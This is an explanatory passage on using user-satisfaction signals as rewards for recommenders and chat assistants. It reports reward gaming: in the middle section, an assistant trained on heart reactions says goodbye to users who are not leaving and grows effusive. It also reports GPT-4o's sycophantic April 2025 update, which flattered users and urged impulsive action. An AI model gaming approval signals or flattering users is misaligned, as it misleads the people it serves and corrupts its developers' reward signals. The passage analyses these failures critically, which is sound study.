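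These systems chose from a database, so a call that went smoothly usually ended with a suitable hotel or laptop. A chat assistant can make up a hotel in a conversation with no hesitation or repeated questions, and an estimator with these inputs could not detect the error.

### Surveys in a recommender system

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, added an estimator to a recommender system on a large commercial platform. The work builds on a 2021 workshop paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. The platform asks users to rate items they have recently watched, read or listened to from 1 to 5, and users answer about 2% of these requests.

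The researchers first compared more than two million survey answers with the share of the item that each person had finished. People tended to finish more of the items they rated highly, but ratings varied widely among people who had finished the same share, so time spent couldn't replace the survey.

The estimator predicts the chance that a user would rate an item 4 or 5. Most survey answers are favourable, so the estimator could be right most of the time by predicting that everyone is satisfied with everything. To discourage this, the researchers gave unfavourable answers extra weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the true proportions of favourable and unfavourable answers. Those proportions come only from people who answered the survey, so the adjustment doesn't remove non-response bias.

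They then multiplied the engagement reward by the predicted chance of satisfaction. On its own, this reduced engagement with unsatisfying items but didn't significantly increase engagement with satisfying ones. The best version also set the reward to zero if the chance was below 0.75. Here is an invented example with two videos:

| Reward | 10 minutes watched, 60% chance of satisfaction | 6 minutes watched, 90% chance of satisfaction |
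|---|---|---|
| Minutes only | 10 | 6 |
| Minutes × chance | 6 | 5.4 |
| Minutes × chance, with a threshold of 0.75 | 0 | 5.4 |

Simple multiplication still gives the first video a higher score because enough extra minutes can make up for lower satisfaction. The threshold prevents this when the chance of satisfaction is below 0.75.

The researchers compared this reward with one based only on engagement in an experiment lasting over a month. With this reward, five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Because so few people answer, the main measure combined engagement with a second model's predictions of satisfaction. By that measure, satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%, both statistically significant.

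These effects are small, partly because the researchers changed only one of several components that propose items, and a separate ranking model makes the final choice. Evaluating the results with the second model is a better test than evaluating them with the estimator itself, because the two are independent. But both predict answers to the same kind of survey, so they may share its biases. The changes in likes (up 0.53%), dislikes (down 1.11%) and dismissals (down 3.03%) are the most convincing results, because none of these had been an input or a target for the estimator.

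Li and colleagues, who studied Kuaishou's questionnaire, describe other ways to cope with having few answers. Some methods estimate how people would respond to items they haven't seen. Another, Q2SP, breaks satisfaction down into smaller rewards that occur more often. Those smaller rewards can change which policy is best unless they take the form that Ng and colleagues showed to be safe.

### Training a chat assistant on hearts

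Developers of chat assistants commonly train a reward model on the judgements of paid annotators, who compare replies using written guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, by researchers at Meta, argues that these annotators may not share users' priorities. The researchers instead used the "Love" reaction, a heart that Meta AI users can attach to a reply.

They chose the heart partly because it was associated with users coming back. When the share of a new user's first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of that user being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for thumbs-up. This doesn't show that earning more hearts would bring more people back, because someone who already likes the assistant may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

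Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart reaction. The researchers trained the estimator on a million replies, chosen so that 10% had one. They treated the rest as negative examples, although most people who are happy with an answer leave no reaction. The estimator therefore predicts which replies attract hearts. These are often warm remarks at the end of a conversation, so a reply that gives a correct departure time would probably score poorly.

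The estimator had predicted changes in hearts well for earlier versions of the assistant, but developers hadn't optimised any of those versions for hearts. The researchers then trained three new versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on Love was 0 in one version, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

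| Weight on Love | Hearts per million replies | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gain of 28% amounts to 280 more hearts per million replies. The 9.7% figure is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes independent prompts, but some people leave many hearts and others leave none.

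The version with the 28% gain lost 16% of its helpfulness score, and both Love-trained versions had lower safety scores than the baseline, although the paper's introduction describes the gain of up to 28% as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". These percentages are based on reward-model scores, so it's hard to know how much worse the replies were. The researchers preferred a weight of 0.1 as the better compromise.

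In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. The version with the largest weight on Love began saying goodbye when users were not leaving. For example, it repeatedly wished a good day to a user who was typing gibberish. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The goodbyes probably account for little of the gain in hearts. If replies containing "bye" kept receiving hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful and enthusiastic tone, since the length of replies barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A designer who removed the goodbyes would still have to decide whether an assistant trained to be more effusive was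 an improvement.

The estimator also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely respond to refusals with Love. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract this. The three rewards applied to separate sets of prompts, so a reply could score high for Love without being helpful. To prevent unnecessary goodbyes, the researchers suggest rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is high. This would work like the recommender's threshold, with helpfulness in place of satisfaction.

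### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's short explanation the next day, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training in more detail. The model writes replies, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI acknowledged that the choice and weighting of these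 signals shape the model's behaviour.

OpenAI's April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the ratings probably added to the sycophancy.

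Several changes can together have this effect even if each looks harmless alone. As an invented example, suppose an honest reply to someone's bad business plan scores 0.20 more than a flattering one, and three proposed changes to the training each reduce the difference by 0.08. Any one change leaves the honest reply 0.12 ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply 0.04 ahead, although nobody has lowered the weight on the original reward. OpenAI said that each of its actual changes had looked beneficial individually.

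OpenAI disclosed that it had added the thumbs signal and that the updated model was sycophantic. It inferred that the signal had contributed to the sycophancy, and called this an early assessment. It did not publish the weights of the reward signals, say what the primary reward signal was, or report how the model would have behaved without the new signal. The ratings are a plausible cause, but the published evidence can't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

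OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly measured the same kind of approval that the update had been trained to get. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model should do well on such a test.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the model anyway because users had responded well to it, and later described this as the wrong decision.

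OpenAI first changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem, then restored the previous version of the model. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and let some users try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results were good. It said it would change how it used feedback, giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not say it would stop training on users' ratings.

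Long-term satisfaction is a better goal than immediate approval, but it is harder to measure. Meta's researchers found that signals such as retention were harder to predict from individual replies. A user may also stay satisfied for months with an assistant that agrees with them. OpenAI planned to let people choose between several default personalities, which would help those who want different styles but would not protect someone who chooses the most flattering one.

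### How well models predict a user's own rating

The personalised satisfaction benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026 gives an idea of how accurate estimators are for chat assistants. Their best method, which draws on each user's past ratings, reached a correlation of 0.36 with users' ratings when it ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In a test on 20 of the users, the same method reached 0.42 with GPT-5.4-mini, which still leaves more than 80% of the variation in ratings unexplained.

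The summary of a user's past ratings includes how the replies they rated 3 differed from those they rated 4. After judging the new replies, the method ranks them and assigns scores in the same proportions as the user's past ratings. If the user gave a 5 to a fifth of earlier replies, the method predicts a 5 for about the top fifth of the new ones.

More conventional estimators did much worse. Two versions of BERT, an older language model, were trained to predict the ratings, but their predictions had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.04 with them. The researchers attribute this to having too little data for so many different users and tasks. Training an estimator may still work with far more data, which Google's and Meta's researchers had, but a developer with a few thousand ratings could easily end up with a reward that is mostly noise.

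Developers particularly need to recognise dissatisfied users. For replies that users rated 3 or lower, the best method using Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the best method that didn't use the person's history. Reusing an earlier score from the same person gave an F1 of only 0.24, even though its correlation with the ratings was nearly as high as the best method's.

An estimator can also predict ratings well without helping a system choose its replies. If one user gives nearly everything a 5 and another gives nearly everything a 3, an estimator that uses only this difference will predict their ratings quite accurately, but it will give every possible reply to the same user the same score. Much of the accuracy in Wang and colleagues' test may come from such differences between users, because reusing a person's earlier score gave nearly as high a correlation. In the Google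 study, too, information about the user and context predicted satisfaction as well as all the information about the item did. To find out whether an estimator is useful as a reward, a designer should test how often it picks the reply that a given user prefers.

Wang and colleagues also used their estimator to compare newer models. Each model wrote the next reply in 300 past conversations, and the estimator predicted how the original user, who never saw the reply, would have rated it. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averaging over 300 replies removes much of the random error, but if the estimator consistently overrates a certain style, models that write in that style will still score too high. Wang and colleagues recommend the benchmark for screening models before a study with real users, and say it can't replace one.

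### Grading against a rubric

A developer can have a language model grade replies against written criteria, called a *rubric*, and use the total score as the reward instead of a predicted rating. The five weighted aspects in *ToolTurns* form such a rubric. Like other hand-written rewards, a rubric depends on someone's choice of criteria and weights.

Two of the methods Wang and colleagues tested used language models to grade with a rubric. Their scores agreed only weakly with users' ratings, so training a system to satisfy those rubrics might do little to please users more. For some criteria, though, disagreement with users is desirable. For example, a grader that can look up the timetable can mark down a wrong answer about the train to Leeds that a user gave five stars.
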